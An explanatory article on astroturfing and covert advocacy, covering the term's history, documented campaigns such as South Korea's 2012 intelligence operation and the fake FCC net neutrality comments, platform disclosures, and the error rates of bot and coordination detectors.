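# Astroturfing, accusations of shilling, and public debate about AI

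## What is astroturfing, and how does it differ from ordinary organised advocacy?

Astroturfing is advocacy that a sponsor organises or pays for and presents as the spontaneous support of independent citizens. The sponsor may be a company, a trade association, a political party or a government, and the support may consist of letters, online comments, product reviews or a staged demonstration. The word is a pun on AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, and "grass roots", the American phrase for ordinary people acting politically on their own initiative. In the dispute over how to regulate artificial intelligence, companies, safety groups and foreign states have all faced accusations of astroturfing.

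Most accounts trace the political use of the word to Lloyd Bentsen, a Democratic senator from Texas. In the summer of 1985, Congress was considering proposals to tax employees' fringe benefits and the growth in value of life insurance policies. The insurance lobby had spent more than $5 million opposing them and generated 1.6 million pieces of mail to lawmakers. Bentsen called the mail he received "generated mail". "A fellow from Texas can tell the difference between grass roots and Astro Turf," he said, in a Washington Post report that Word Histories' *‘Astroturf’* (2021) reprints.

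The story has often been retold with errors. In one version, the letters came from opponents of a tax on alcohol. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026) repeat that version in *Inauthentic Authenticity*, though they doubt whether the story is accurate. It probably confuses the 1985 remark with a later one. Barrett (2004), in *Astroturf*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, quotes both the 1985 remark and one from April 1986, when Bentsen made the same joke about coupons from the liquor industry. Bentsen did not invent the joke. Word Histories found the American writer Sam Smith using it in June 1972, when he dismissed that year's populist presidential candidates as "just a bunch of salesmen hawking Astroturf".

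According to Time's *Peddling Influence*, the insurers' direct mail campaign brought Congress 7 million preprinted, postage-paid cards that year, alongside television spots and a film for insurance agents, and the campaign succeeded. Whether it was astroturfing in the strict sense depends on who signed the cards and whether the insurers hid their role, neither of which is clear from Bentsen's joke.

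### Neighbouring terms

Dictionary definitions of astroturfing emphasise concealment. Merriam-Webster's entry requires that a "concealed group or organization" start and control the activity. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining astroturfing* that advocacy under the sponsor's own name is ordinary lobbying or advertising.

A shill is a person who promotes a position for undisclosed pay or interest while posing as independent. A front group is an organisation that appears independent but is created, funded or directed by a sponsor it does not name. A sock puppet is a false online identity run by someone posing as a different person, and one operator may run dozens of them. A bot is an account operated wholly or partly by software, and many bots are harmless, such as those that post earthquake alerts. In online arguments, people use "bot" for any account they distrust, but many astroturfing accounts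 are run by hand. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019), a study of a covert campaign by South Korea's intelligence service, treats bots as one tool that such a campaign may use.

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a platform-policy term for accounts that act together while misleading others about who they are or who directs them. This definition is close to the wording in Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019). The company's current rule, in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, applies where false identities are central to an operation and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier condition that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate. The category therefore only partly overlaps with astroturfing. A ring of fake accounts running a scam could break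 Meta's rule with no advocacy involved, and a shill who posts under their own name from their only account uses no false identity.

The last term, "mass comment campaign", is used in government rulemaking. US agencies must, with some exceptions, invite public comments on proposed rules and consider the relevant ones. A mass comment campaign is an organised effort to send officials many similar messages, and it is legitimate if the named senders are real and consented. Steven Balla and colleagues, in a report that The Living Library summarises, use the term for campaigns in which organisations arrange large numbers of identical or nearly identical comments. In *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, distinguishes mass comments from falsely attributed ones, whose supposed authors never submitted them.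 It treats computer-generated comments, which language models have since made easy to write, as a third category. ACUS avoids implying that mass participation is itself a problem.

Nearly all effective advocacy has an organiser. Unions, churches and business lobbies ask their members to write to officials and often supply the words. *The astroturfing industry* (Carrigan, 2015) quotes the sociologist Edward Walker on consultants who recruit real citizens to speak up for paying clients, using methods that social movements and advocacy groups developed first. Keller and colleagues admit that the line between astroturfing and genuine movements is blurred, since established institutions help such movements to organise and sincere believers join astroturfing campaigns. The Christian Science Monitor's *The time-honored practice of Astroturf lobbying* makes a similar point about Washington, where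 a campaign that one person considers astroturf can seem genuine to another.

Tight coordination is not enough to define astroturfing, because a union that sends ten thousand members the same text on the same morning may be as tightly coordinated as a secret service. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, place group behaviour on a spectrum from unrelated users, through grassroots movements, to central direction. This spectrum is useful for finding suspicious accounts.

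### Who is speaking, and who is behind them

Alloing and colleagues propose a better test. They reviewed the literature, including 41 articles devoted wholly to astroturfing, and found no stable definition, so they classify campaigns by the authenticity of the public taking part and the sincerity of the sponsor. A public is authentic if its members do not disguise who they are or pose as part of a group to which they do not belong; fake accounts and paid participants make it inauthentic. A sponsor is sincere if it presents itself openly as the sponsor. Both are matters of degree, and neither depends on the content of the message.

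An invented example helps. Suppose a government proposes that every freight train must carry two drivers, and a drivers' union wants the rule passed. Its argument is a single sentence, "A driver working alone is more likely to miss a signal," and suppose that the sentence is true. The union can put it before the public in several ways:

| What the union does | Is the sponsor open? | Are the citizens genuine? | Astroturfing? |
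|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a form letter in its own name, which real members choose to sign | Yes | Yes | No |
| Buys a newspaper advertisement that carries its name | Yes | No citizen claims to speak | No |
| Pays a retired driver to post the sentence online, with no mention of the money | No | A real person, but a paid one | Yes |
| Files the sentence as a public comment from a stranger who has never heard of the rule | No | No | Yes |

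The form letter is what Alloing and colleagues call a genuine mobilisation, even though its wording is borrowed. Nina Mendelson, in a separate statement attached to the ACUS guidance, points out that well-funded companies usually hire lawyers to write their comments, and everyone still attributes the views to the companies. She would treat individuals who use a group's language the same way.

The advertisement is harder to classify. If the union hired actors to play drivers, the scheme would class them as an inauthentic public with an open sponsor. Alloing and colleagues put a real case in that category: tweets, supposedly from Amazon employees, that backed the company's campaign against unionisation. The tweets clearly served Amazon's interest, yet they passed for workers' own opinions. An advertisement that carries its buyer's name involves no such pretence. The two questions therefore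 do not settle every case, and one must also ask whether the sponsor passed the message off as spontaneous.

The paid post and the stranger's comment fall into the same category, but they are wrong in different ways. The retired driver is a shill who agreed to speak and may believe every word, but he hides the payment. Bell Canada did something similar in 2014, when it encouraged its employees to post favourable reviews of its apps, and it paid a fine for it. The stranger never agreed to the comment. Alloing and colleagues treat stolen identities as an intermediate case, since the person is real and someone else exploits that fact. For an official reading it, though, the stranger's comment is worse than the shill's post because it contains no information about what the named person thinks.

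None of the union's four options combines a hidden sponsor with sincere supporters, as a front group does. Friends of Glass, for example, presents itself as a movement of European citizens who favour glass bottles. Its website and Facebook page do not make clear that a public relations agency runs it for the bottle manufacturers. Alloing and colleagues argue that its supporters are genuine because they too were deceived.

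### A true message can still be forged support

The sentence about lone drivers is equally true in all four cases. Astroturfing therefore differs from disinformation, which usually means false information spread to deceive. A politician who lies under their own name is spreading disinformation without astroturfing, while the retired driver's post is astroturfing but not disinformation.

Not all scholars separate astroturfing from disinformation. Keller and colleagues accept that an astroturfing campaign's content can be completely truthful, but they still class it as disinformation because it deceives the audience about who is taking part. Alloing and colleagues hold that the two are not intrinsically linked, since astroturfers sometimes spread verified information, and some of what they do, such as liking a post, is hard to call disinformation at all. The two positions differ little in substance,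 because both locate the deception in the speakers' identity. Keeping the terms separate is still useful in practice, because it reminds readers that fact-checking will not expose fake supporters and that an argument may be sound even if the people making it were hired.

Who makes an argument matters even when the argument is sound, because public debate also treats voices as evidence of how many people hold a view and how strongly. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, define online astroturfing by the false impression it creates that an opinion has widespread public support. A thousand genuine letters against a rule show an official that a thousand people each decided to write. If one sponsor forged nine hundred of the letters, they show only that a hundred people decided to write and that the sponsor had money to spend.

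Letters are also evidence of how strongly people feel, roughly in proportion to the effort of sending them, and a preprinted, postage-paid card takes very little. Readers can correct for this when the organiser is open about its role. An official who knows that the union asked its members to write can take ten thousand signatures to mean only that ten thousand people agreed enough to sign. Someone who reads the retired driver's post doesn't know that any correction is needed.

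Commentators disagree about how much weight such counts should have. Richard Pierce, in another statement attached to the ACUS guidance, argues that they should have none in rulemaking. He writes that an agency should decide on data and analysis, and that the number of comments for or against a rule doesn't reliably measure public opinion anyway. Mendelson agrees that rulemaking is not a vote but thinks that a large volume of comments can alert an agency to resistance it has missed. Her example is the US Coast Guard's plan, in the early 2000s, for live-fire weapons practice zones in the Great Lakes. The Coast Guard considered the plan justified but eventually abandoned it. She argues that it would have detected the opposition if it had seriously sought comment.

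If Pierce is right, fake mass comments should have no effect on an agency and are mostly a nuisance. But a commenter's identity can still matter. A wheelchair user who comments on a rule about accessible bathrooms knows things that other commenters do not, and ACUS warns that a false name can deceive an agency when the commenter claims first-hand knowledge. Numbers matter more to legislators because they answer to voters, so Bentsen had good reason to want to know how many voters had really written.

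### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone judging public support can mistakenly accept fake support or dismiss genuine support. An official who takes the retired driver for a volunteer makes the first error, and one who throws out the union members' letters because they all read alike makes the second.

The liquor coupons of 1986 show how easy it is to make the second error. The Distilled Spirits Council had run newspaper advertisements against higher excise taxes, with a coupon for readers to clip and send to Congress. Bentsen cited the coupons as an example of artificial turf. But Popik's *Astroturf (Astroturfing)* quotes a National Journal article in which Bentsen said that senders had altered a third of the 190 coupons his office received so that they supported the tax. An office that discarded every preprinted form would have thrown away about sixty messages that contradicted the sponsor's.

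Reducing one error can increase the other. A clerk who sets aside all letters with repeated wording will stop more forgeries but also more letters from real union members, while one who accepts any letter with a plausible name will let more of both through. The same problem arises with software. Schoch and colleagues flag accounts that post identical text within a set time of one another. With a short window they flagged few ordinary users, but a much longer one produced more false positives, meaning genuine people wrongly classed as part of a campaign. Better evidence can reduce one error without increasing the other. For example, a telephone call to the person named on a comment may expose a stolen identity without silencing any real union member. An official who has no such evidence and becomes more suspicious should expect to turn away more real people along with the fakes.

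## How common is covert advocacy by states and companies?

Nobody knows how common covert advocacy is, because researchers can't count operations that stay secret. They can count the accounts or messages in a campaign that a court, leak or official inquiry has exposed, and the operations that platforms report removing. To estimate a general rate from either count, they also need a total to compare it with, such as all the comments people filed on a set of rules, and an estimate of the number of undetected fakes.

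### Campaigns with good records

On 11 December 2012, less than ten days before South Korea's presidential election, news broke that an opposition congressman had found an agent of the National Intelligence Service in an off-site office. The agency was using it to post messages online supporting the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye. The agent locked herself in for more than 40 hours and deleted more than 180 files, but prosecutors later recovered emails that listed Twitter accounts and their passwords. The court record, which Keller and colleagues used as independent proof of which accounts were fake, lists 1,008 account names belonging to 716 separate accounts.

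The court's list of accounts was incomplete. Prosecutors wanted to submit tweets from another 400 accounts, but the judge refused. Keller and colleagues looked for accounts that posted in step with the known ones and found 834 more that probably belonged to the campaign. In a sample covering June to December 2012, the known and suspected accounts together sent about 705,000 of some 60 million original tweets from Korean-language accounts, just over 1%. The sample held a tenth of all Twitter posts, so the campaign may have sent more than 7 million. Most of that estimate comes from the suspected accounts. Accounts on the court's list sent about 100,000 of the sampled tweets, or roughly one in 600. Those tweets drew about 50,000 retweets, about 40% of them from other accounts in the campaign.

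In August 2017 the agency's own investigators found that it had run up to 30 teams that included civilians, according to DW's *S. Korea's spy agency influenced 2012 elections* (2017). Taipei Times (2017) reported that the teams worked for more than two years before the 2012 elections and posted on web portals as well as Twitter, so the Twitter figures understate the size of the programme by an unknown amount. Also in August 2017, the High Court sentenced the agency's former director to four years in prison for election interference.

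The evidence on China comes from a leak in December 2014, when an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of fewer than half a million people in Jiangxi province. People had long suspected the Chinese government of hiring commenters, nicknamed the "50 cent party" after the supposed fee per post. Workers had reported their posts to the office in these emails, and King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted 43,757 of the posts for *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*. More than 200 government agencies had contributed 99.3% of them, and the researchers found no evidence of any fee.

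Most of the leaked posts praised China, its martyrs and its revolutionary history, often in bursts that seemed timed to draw attention away from unrest. Journalists, academics and ordinary users had mostly believed that the commenters argued with the government's critics. King and colleagues sampled 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50 cent party, and 65% of these either argued a political point or taunted foreign countries. None of the 200 leaked posts in a random sample did either, so an attempt to measure the operation by counting belligerent nationalists would have counted mostly the wrong people.

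The study is best known for its estimate that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year. King and colleagues reached it in several steps:

1. The archive held 30,215 posts from one 365-day period.
2. The researchers found 1,031 accounts in the district that appeared to exist almost entirely for this work, and only 202 of them were in the archive. They scaled the posts up in the same proportion, to 154,216.
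3. Dividing by the district's estimated number of internet users gave 0.531 posts per user.
4. Applying that rate to Jiangxi gave 10.65 million posts. They then scaled the provincial total up to China's 617.58 million internet users.

Each step assumes that places without leaked emails resemble the one place with them, and the result is sensitive to the details. Scaling up from the district implies about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi, but the calculation uses 14.68 million when scaling up to the country. Applying the district's rate directly to the whole country would give about 328 million posts. King and colleagues give no formal margin of error, but they state their assumptions so that others can change them.

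The study puts the total on commercial social media at about 80 billion posts a year and describes one in every 178 as fabricated. That ratio is based on all 448 million fabricated posts, but more than half of them appeared on government websites. The 212 million on commercial sites make up about one in 380 of the posts there.

The evidence that the practice was national is stronger than the evidence for its volume. The researchers privately messaged accounts across China that they suspected of taking part, and asked in friendly terms whether the owner had experience of "public opinion guidance". Of those who answered, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of commenters known from the leak and 19% of ordinary users. Only 6.5% of the people they contacted replied.

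### The net neutrality comments

The best-documented case of covert advocacy by companies comes from the United States, where the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, invited comments in 2017 on repealing its net neutrality rules. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Pew Research Center (2017) counted 21.7 million electronic comments between late April and the end of August, compared with nearly four million submissions of all kinds in a similar proceeding in 2014.

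New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, investigated and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of more than 22 million comments were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, an Associated Press story on the findings, gives their origins:

| Origin | Comments | Position on net neutrality | Approximate share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | 8.5 million | Against | 39% |
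| One 19-year-old in California | 7.7 million | For | 35% |
| Unidentified | 1.6 million | For | 7% |
| All other comments, not found to be fake | About 4 million | Mixed | 19% |

Only the 8.5 million belong in a count of covert advocacy by companies. Blaming the industry for all 18 million would more than double its share and overlook that just over half of the fakes took the opposite side. One teenager was responsible for 7.7 million, nearly as many as the industry campaign, so a raw total says little about the number of operators.

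An industry group called Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 50 cents per fake comment. The aim was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal, according to internal documents quoted in Law&Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*. The money went to lead generators, firms that offer discounts or free trials in return for people's contact details and then sell those details. These firms were supposed to ask each person to agree to a comment. One of them instead copied about 1.4 million names from records stolen in a data breach, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*. It had claimed that its advertisements persuaded more than 1.5 million people.

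The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud, though she criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role. On that evidence, the companies thought they were paying for a campaign by consenting citizens, with the sponsor concealed, but received millions of forgeries. In 2021, three contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million. Three more agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023 (Insurance Journal, 2023).

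The other work of the contractors that settled in 2021 gives some reason to doubt that net neutrality was an isolated case. They had worked on more than 100 other advocacy campaigns, producing over a million comments to federal agencies and 3.5 million digital signatures for letters and petitions, according to Law&Crime. It would be wrong to add those totals to the 8.5 million, because some of the people named may have agreed to the use of their names.

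### What platforms disclose

For broader counts, researchers have relied on lists of operations that the platforms themselves exposed. Twitter began publishing data on hidden information campaigns in October 2018. Schoch and colleagues combined everything it had released by February 2021 with the South Korean case and counted 46 campaigns across several continents. For Facebook and its parent company, Meta, an unsigned tally called the *CIB & ATP Enforcement Intelligence Dashboard* lists 214 operations from April 2018 to late 2025, drawn from 71 company reports. These lists show that covert campaigns have occurred in many countries, but they reflect what two companies caught and chose to announce.

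Recent disclosures have been few and have mostly described operations with little reach. Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025 covered three networks, from China, Iran and Romania. Meta removed all three before they gained much traction, according to the security firm Anvilogic's *Coordinated Influence Campaigns Exposed in Meta’s Q1 2025 Adversarial Report* (2025). The Romanian network had also used YouTube, X and TikTok, but Meta removed it before it built an audience among genuine communities, according to the company's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025).

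Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) examines an Iranian operation caught at an early stage and a domestic Pakistani one that used AI extensively. Novruz's *Meta removes Iran-linked network targeting Azerbaijan in latest threat report* (2026) reports that an Iran-linked network aimed at Azerbaijan had 367 Facebook accounts, three pages and 360 Instagram accounts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in September, returns to Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation that had changed its methods, and has a separate section on influence operations that use AI.

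The number of accounts in a network is a poor guide to its audience, since one operator can create hundreds of accounts that nobody follows. The networks that Meta reports have low engagement partly because Meta deletes some of them before they have had much chance to find readers. Their low engagement is therefore weak evidence of what they might have achieved, and even weaker evidence about the networks that Meta missed.

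AI laboratories also publish such findings, but their cases can overlap with the platforms'. Meta linked the Iranian network it found in early 2025 to activity that OpenAI and Microsoft had described in August 2024, and it had opened its investigation after Google's threat analysts sent it information. Adding up every company's disclosures would therefore count some operations more than once. A laboratory can see what operators ask its model to write, but it needs evidence from the platforms to learn whether anyone read the result.

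### Why discovered cases do not give a rate

Suppose a platform announces ten operations in a year. The true total would be about twenty if its investigators catch half of all operations, or about five hundred if they catch one in fifty. The ten cases alone don't show which total is closer, and they are unlikely to be typical of the rest.

Clumsy operations are easier to find. The South Korean agents had to report how many tweets they sent and how many followers they gained, so many of them pasted the same message into several accounts. Keller and colleagues argue that such shortcuts both expose a campaign and limit its effect, because copied messages from accounts with no history do little to engage real users. A better-run campaign would be harder to catch and might reach more people, so the known cases probably make covert advocacy look less effective than it is, though nobody can say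 by how much.

Companies also decide what to publish, how to divide it up, and how often to report. Twitter did not reveal exactly how it found the campaigns in its archive. It released data on an Iranian campaign in batches several months apart, although Schoch and colleagues found accounts in different batches posting the same messages almost simultaneously. Those accounts could be counted as one campaign or several. Meta published monthly reports during much of 2021, later moved to quarterly ones, and now describes its reports as semiannual. Its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) covered two quarters at once. The number of reports would therefore have fallen even if the number of operations had stayed the same.

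Meta does publish true prevalence figures for some other problems. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15% to 0.16%, estimated by labelling samples of content. That method works for violence because reviewers can usually recognise it by looking at a post, but they can't find out who paid for an endorsement that way.

Outside researchers have lost some of their ability to check for covert advocacy. For 2012, Keller and colleagues had access to an archive of a tenth of all tweets, collected as users sent them. Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2024) studied the run-up to that year's US election in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*. They gathered posts from X through its public web interface and took Facebook data from CrowdTangle, a research tool that had closed by the time they wrote. Keller and colleagues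 warn that if platforms permanently delete the accounts they remove, nobody can return to the data when a court case or a leak later reveals who ran them.

Even with good data, software that flags suspicious accounts does not necessarily show how common fake accounts are. One method that Cinus and colleagues used links accounts that post very similar text, then picks out the top 0.5% by how well connected they are to other well-connected accounts. This helps researchers find accounts to investigate, but it cannot show what share of all accounts is fake, because the number flagged depends largely on the cut-off the researchers chose.

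Corporate campaigns are probably the most undercounted. Schoch and colleagues studied campaigns by political actors, so their inventory could easily miss a company that forges support for a softer regulation. Governments also have foreign rivals with intelligence services and a motive to expose them, whereas a broadband company's competitors may want the same rule repealed. The net neutrality findings took a news investigation, a state attorney general with access to internal documents, and nearly four years, and few public comment periods receive that much scrutiny. The small number of proven corporate cases is therefore weak evidence that such campaigns are rare.

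### What a defensible estimate looks like

A defensible estimate needs a random sample from a defined set of messages over a stated period, rather than a collection of scandals. It also needs a clear test of what counts as fake and a margin of error. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021), a study by the US Congress's audit office, comes close to this standard. GAO drew random samples of electronic comments with email addresses from proceedings at ten federal agencies that had accepted comments between 2013 and 2017, then asked the supposed senders whether they had submitted them.

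Depending on the agency, between 5% and 30% of these people said they had not submitted the comments, and between 48% and 87% confirmed that they had. The margins of error were nine percentage points or less. At the agency with the lowest rate of confirmation, at least a fifth of people must have given neither answer, so the results there are quite uncertain. At eight of the ten agencies, most comments had no email address, so the survey could not cover them.

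GAO estimated that, at ten US agencies in those years, 5% to 30% of people whose email addresses appeared on comments denied having sent them. This does not establish that up to 30% of public comments are astroturfing, because some people may have forgotten a form they filled in years before, and a false name does not prove that a sponsor was involved. The figures could also leave out some astroturfing, since a paid shill who used their own name could truthfully confirm the comment, as could a sincere supporter of a front group.

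To estimate how common hidden sponsorship is, researchers would have to ask a random sample of senders who had contacted them, whether anyone had paid them, and whether they knew who was behind the request. Some senders would not know and some would lie, so researchers would also need contracts and payment records from the firms that organised the messages. New York's Attorney General obtained internal documents for one proceeding, but nobody has done the same for a random sample of proceedings.

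## How is covert coordination detected, and how often are detectors wrong?

Investigators looking for a covert campaign usually have to work out from public posts alone which accounts are fake or secretly directed, because they rarely have contracts or payment records to start with. Early researchers judged each account by how closely it resembled a bot. Many researchers now compare accounts with one another instead, because scores for single accounts proved unreliable and people run many astroturfing accounts by hand.

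### Bot scores

The best-known scoring tool, Botometer, calculates more than 1,000 features of a Twitter account, including its posting times, wording and contacts. It compares them with those of accounts that people have labelled as bots or humans, and gives a score from 0 to 1, sometimes shown as 0 to 5. A high score means the account resembles the labelled bots, so anyone who wants to count bots must choose a cut-off. Earlier studies used cut-offs from 2.5 to 4 out of 5, according to *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026). *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) explains that the tool returned in September 2024 as Botometer X, which provides past scores. New research still relies on it.

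Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, tested Botometer on the accounts of people whose identities were certain. In April 2018, at the usual cut-off of 2.5, it classified 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. By May 2019 this had fallen to 0.4%, possibly because the developers had added those accounts to the training data as examples of humans. That month, Botometer still misclassified 12% of Nobel laureates and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa as bots. It also misclassified 60.7% of the bots in one public collection as humans.

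Gallwitz and Kreil then repeated a study by Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger (a different Keller from the one who studied South Korea), which had found that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. With the same cut-off of 3.8, the share in May 2019 was 51.8%, or 270,572 accounts. They picked every 2,500th of these accounts and examined all 109 by hand. In this and their other checks, they inspected hundreds of flagged accounts and found no automated account that posed as a person to sway opinion. Their check is limited because a bot good enough to fool the software might also fool a human reader. But *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study, had a similar result. It examined all 272 accounts in its sample that scored above 0.4 out of 1 and found only 11 suspected bots.

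### Why most flags can be wrong

Part of the problem is that when fake accounts are rare, any kind of detector can classify most accounts correctly and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 accounts are fake, so the base rate, or share of accounts that are fake, is 1%. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real people will flag 900 fake accounts and 4,950 of the 99,000 real ones. Only 900 of its 5,850 flags, or 15%, are correct.

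If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of real people, it would flag 99 of them, and 90% of its flags would be right. The base rate matters just as much, as these figures for the same detector show:

| Fake accounts among 100,000 | Correct flags if 5% of real people are flagged | Correct flags if 0.1% of real people are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 99% |

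Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, found the same effect with real scores. They collected Botometer scores over three months for 4,134 accounts, among them German and American politicians and openly declared bots. They weighted the sample so that 15% of the accounts were bots, a common estimate for Twitter at the time. At a cut-off of 0.76, the tool missed about 80% of the bots, and 41% of the accounts it flagged belonged to humans. That share rose to 76% when the humans in the sample were all German politicians.

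The 41% figure implies that the tool wrongly flagged only about 2.5% of the humans. But if 1% of accounts were bots, the same error rates would make about 92% of the flags wrong. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested the third version of Botometer and acknowledge that the fourth performed better overall.

Unverified flags are an even worse basis for estimating how many fakes exist. In the worked example the detector flags 5.85% of accounts when only 1% are fake. A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for this:

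true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

With the right values, (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) gives 1%. But a researcher who believed the false-positive rate was 4% instead of 5% would get 2.2%, more than double the true figure. Few researchers know their error rates that precisely for the population they are studying.

Gallwitz and Kreil add that the usual method is circular. Botometer's standard score assumes that about half of all accounts are bots, and an alternative score assumes 15%. Lowering the cut-off has the same effect as assuming more bots, so researchers who expect many bots can get that result by choosing a low cut-off.

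One way to reduce false positives is to require two detectors to agree. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026) counts an account as a bot only if Botometer and at least one of several other models flag it. In the worked example, a second detector with the same error rates would also flag 810 of the 900 fakes and about 248 of the 4,950 real people flagged by the first, so 77% of the remaining flags would be right. That holds only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Most of the German politicians whom Botometer misclassified had barely used their accounts, and another model that treats inactivity as suspicious would misclassify them too.

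### Comparing accounts with one another

Even a perfect bot detector would miss an intelligence agent who types his own posts. Keller and colleagues therefore looked for signs that a group of accounts was working together. As they put it in GESIS's *It’s not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter* (2019), "Looking at accounts individually may not reveal much". Their method, which Schoch and colleagues later applied to campaigns around the world, has four steps:

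1. **Choose a trace.** The researchers used "co-tweeting", in which two accounts post the same original message within one minute, and "co-retweeting", in which two accounts share the same third party's post within one minute.
2. **Link the accounts.** Each pair that shares a trace gets a link, and the links form a network.
3. **Set a threshold.** Schoch and colleagues ignored accounts with ten or fewer tweets, and they linked two accounts for co-retweeting only if it happened at least ten times.
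4. **Check the result.** The researchers counted how many known campaign accounts had at least one link, and how many ordinary users did.

The last step depends on ground truth, independent proof of which accounts were fake, such as the South Korean court's list. The listed accounts posted roughly 100,000 original tweets, and about 45,000 of these were messages that more than one of the accounts had posted. More than half of the matching posts appeared in the same second, and over 85% within a minute.

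Keller and colleagues used the same method to identify most of the 834 further accounts they suspected. The largest cluster of co-tweeting accounts had 730 members. The court's list named 68 of them, and the researchers treated the other 662 as suspects. The agency had hurriedly shut down its accounts after it was exposed, so the researchers checked which accounts were still active years later. Only 7.7% of the 662 were, compared with 40% of a random sample of users and 0.5% of the known campaign accounts. Like the known agents, the suspects also posted mostly in office hours and rarely at weekends.

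This is good evidence about the group as a whole but weaker evidence about any one member, because an account could join the cluster through a chain of links without ever matching a known agent. The researchers reasoned that a real campaign account was unlikely to remain active, so the 50 or so that did are the most likely false positives.

### How well the method works

Schoch and colleagues knew of 46 campaigns and analysed the 33 that had produced at least 50,000 tweets. On average, the one-minute rule picked up 74% of the accounts in each campaign. That figure covers only accounts that investigators had already exposed, so it doesn't show how many other accounts or whole campaigns the method would miss.

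To measure false positives, the study used comparison groups for four of the campaigns, which had targeted audiences in six countries. Each campaign account was matched with an ordinary user in the target country who tweeted about as often. A stricter comparison used people who had also posted the hashtags that the campaign was trying to infiltrate, since random users might tweet only about unrelated topics such as football. In the American part of the campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake accounts, the method found more than 80% of the campaign's accounts and wrongly flagged about 1% of the ordinary users.

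Even with those low error rates, if 1,000 of 100,000 accounts were fake, the method would flag 800 fakes and 990 real people, so fewer than half of its flags would be right. The false-positive rate could also be higher in practice, because Schoch and colleagues compared ordinary users only with one another, in a group as large as the campaign. In a much larger crowd, a user is more likely to post the same words as a stranger within the same minute. Requiring repeated matches reduces that risk.

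The ground truth may also be circular. Twitter supplied most of the campaign accounts and did not fully disclose how it had found them. If it had looked for synchronised posting, a test of synchronised posting was bound to do well. The South Korean case avoids this problem because prosecutors took the account names from agents' emails. Twitter also said it had used information from law enforcement and industry partners, and data that outsiders can't see, such as the internet addresses from which people log in.

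### Why hired supporters repeat themselves

Schoch and colleagues explain the pattern with principal–agent theory, an economic theory about employers who cannot easily see how well their workers do the job. Someone who runs an astroturfing campaign can easily count posts, but judging whether each false persona is convincing takes time. Workers who don't care about the cause therefore have little reason to vary what they write. They also share an employer and instructions. The South Korean agents received their tasks at daily meetings, then posted from internet cafés, and they routinely created 20 or more accounts at once.

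Posting patterns can also reveal supervision. Campaign accounts in many countries posted mostly during working hours and went quiet at weekends (Fridays for campaigns linked to Iran and the United Arab Emirates). Volunteers post more in the evening, and they tend to pick up a message from one another over hours or days and put it in their own words.

The theory predicts how hired workers behave, but fans, activists and union members also coordinate. Schoch and colleagues tested their method on a German campaign they judged genuine, in which people posted messages encouraging others to get vaccinated against Covid-19. Participants matched one another no more often than random users did. That is encouraging, but they were writing personal messages, and union members who all paste in a form letter would be much harder to tell from hired accounts. Ordinary retweeting was the least reliable signal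 in the tests, because people who simply agree with a campaign also retweet it.

*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 122 papers and found many variants of the method. Researchers have linked accounts that share the same web addresses, hashtags, images or replies, or, on TikTok, the same audio. Their time windows range from one second to 11 days. Most studies used data from Twitter, now X, so their results may not apply to other platforms.

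According to the survey, researchers usually set their thresholds arbitrarily. The field also lacks null models, which are statistical baselines for how much similarity to expect among unconnected people. Without one, a researcher can't easily tell whether forty matching posts are suspicious or just what happens when thousands of people react to the same speech.

Mannocci and colleagues also stress that finding coordination does not show whether it is deceptive. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok organised to reserve seats at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and not turn up. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because it involved no fake accounts and did not mislead Facebook's users. Researchers most often use bot scores to judge whether a group is authentic, but this brings back the errors that group methods were meant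 to avoid. A network of matching posts also does not show who sponsored it, so identifying the sponsor takes other evidence, such as court records or the tracking links in some paid posts.

### Campaigns written by AI

The principal–agent explanation depends on the fact that original writing takes effort. With a language model, producing a thousand different versions of a message takes almost no effort, so lazy workers may leave fewer traces.

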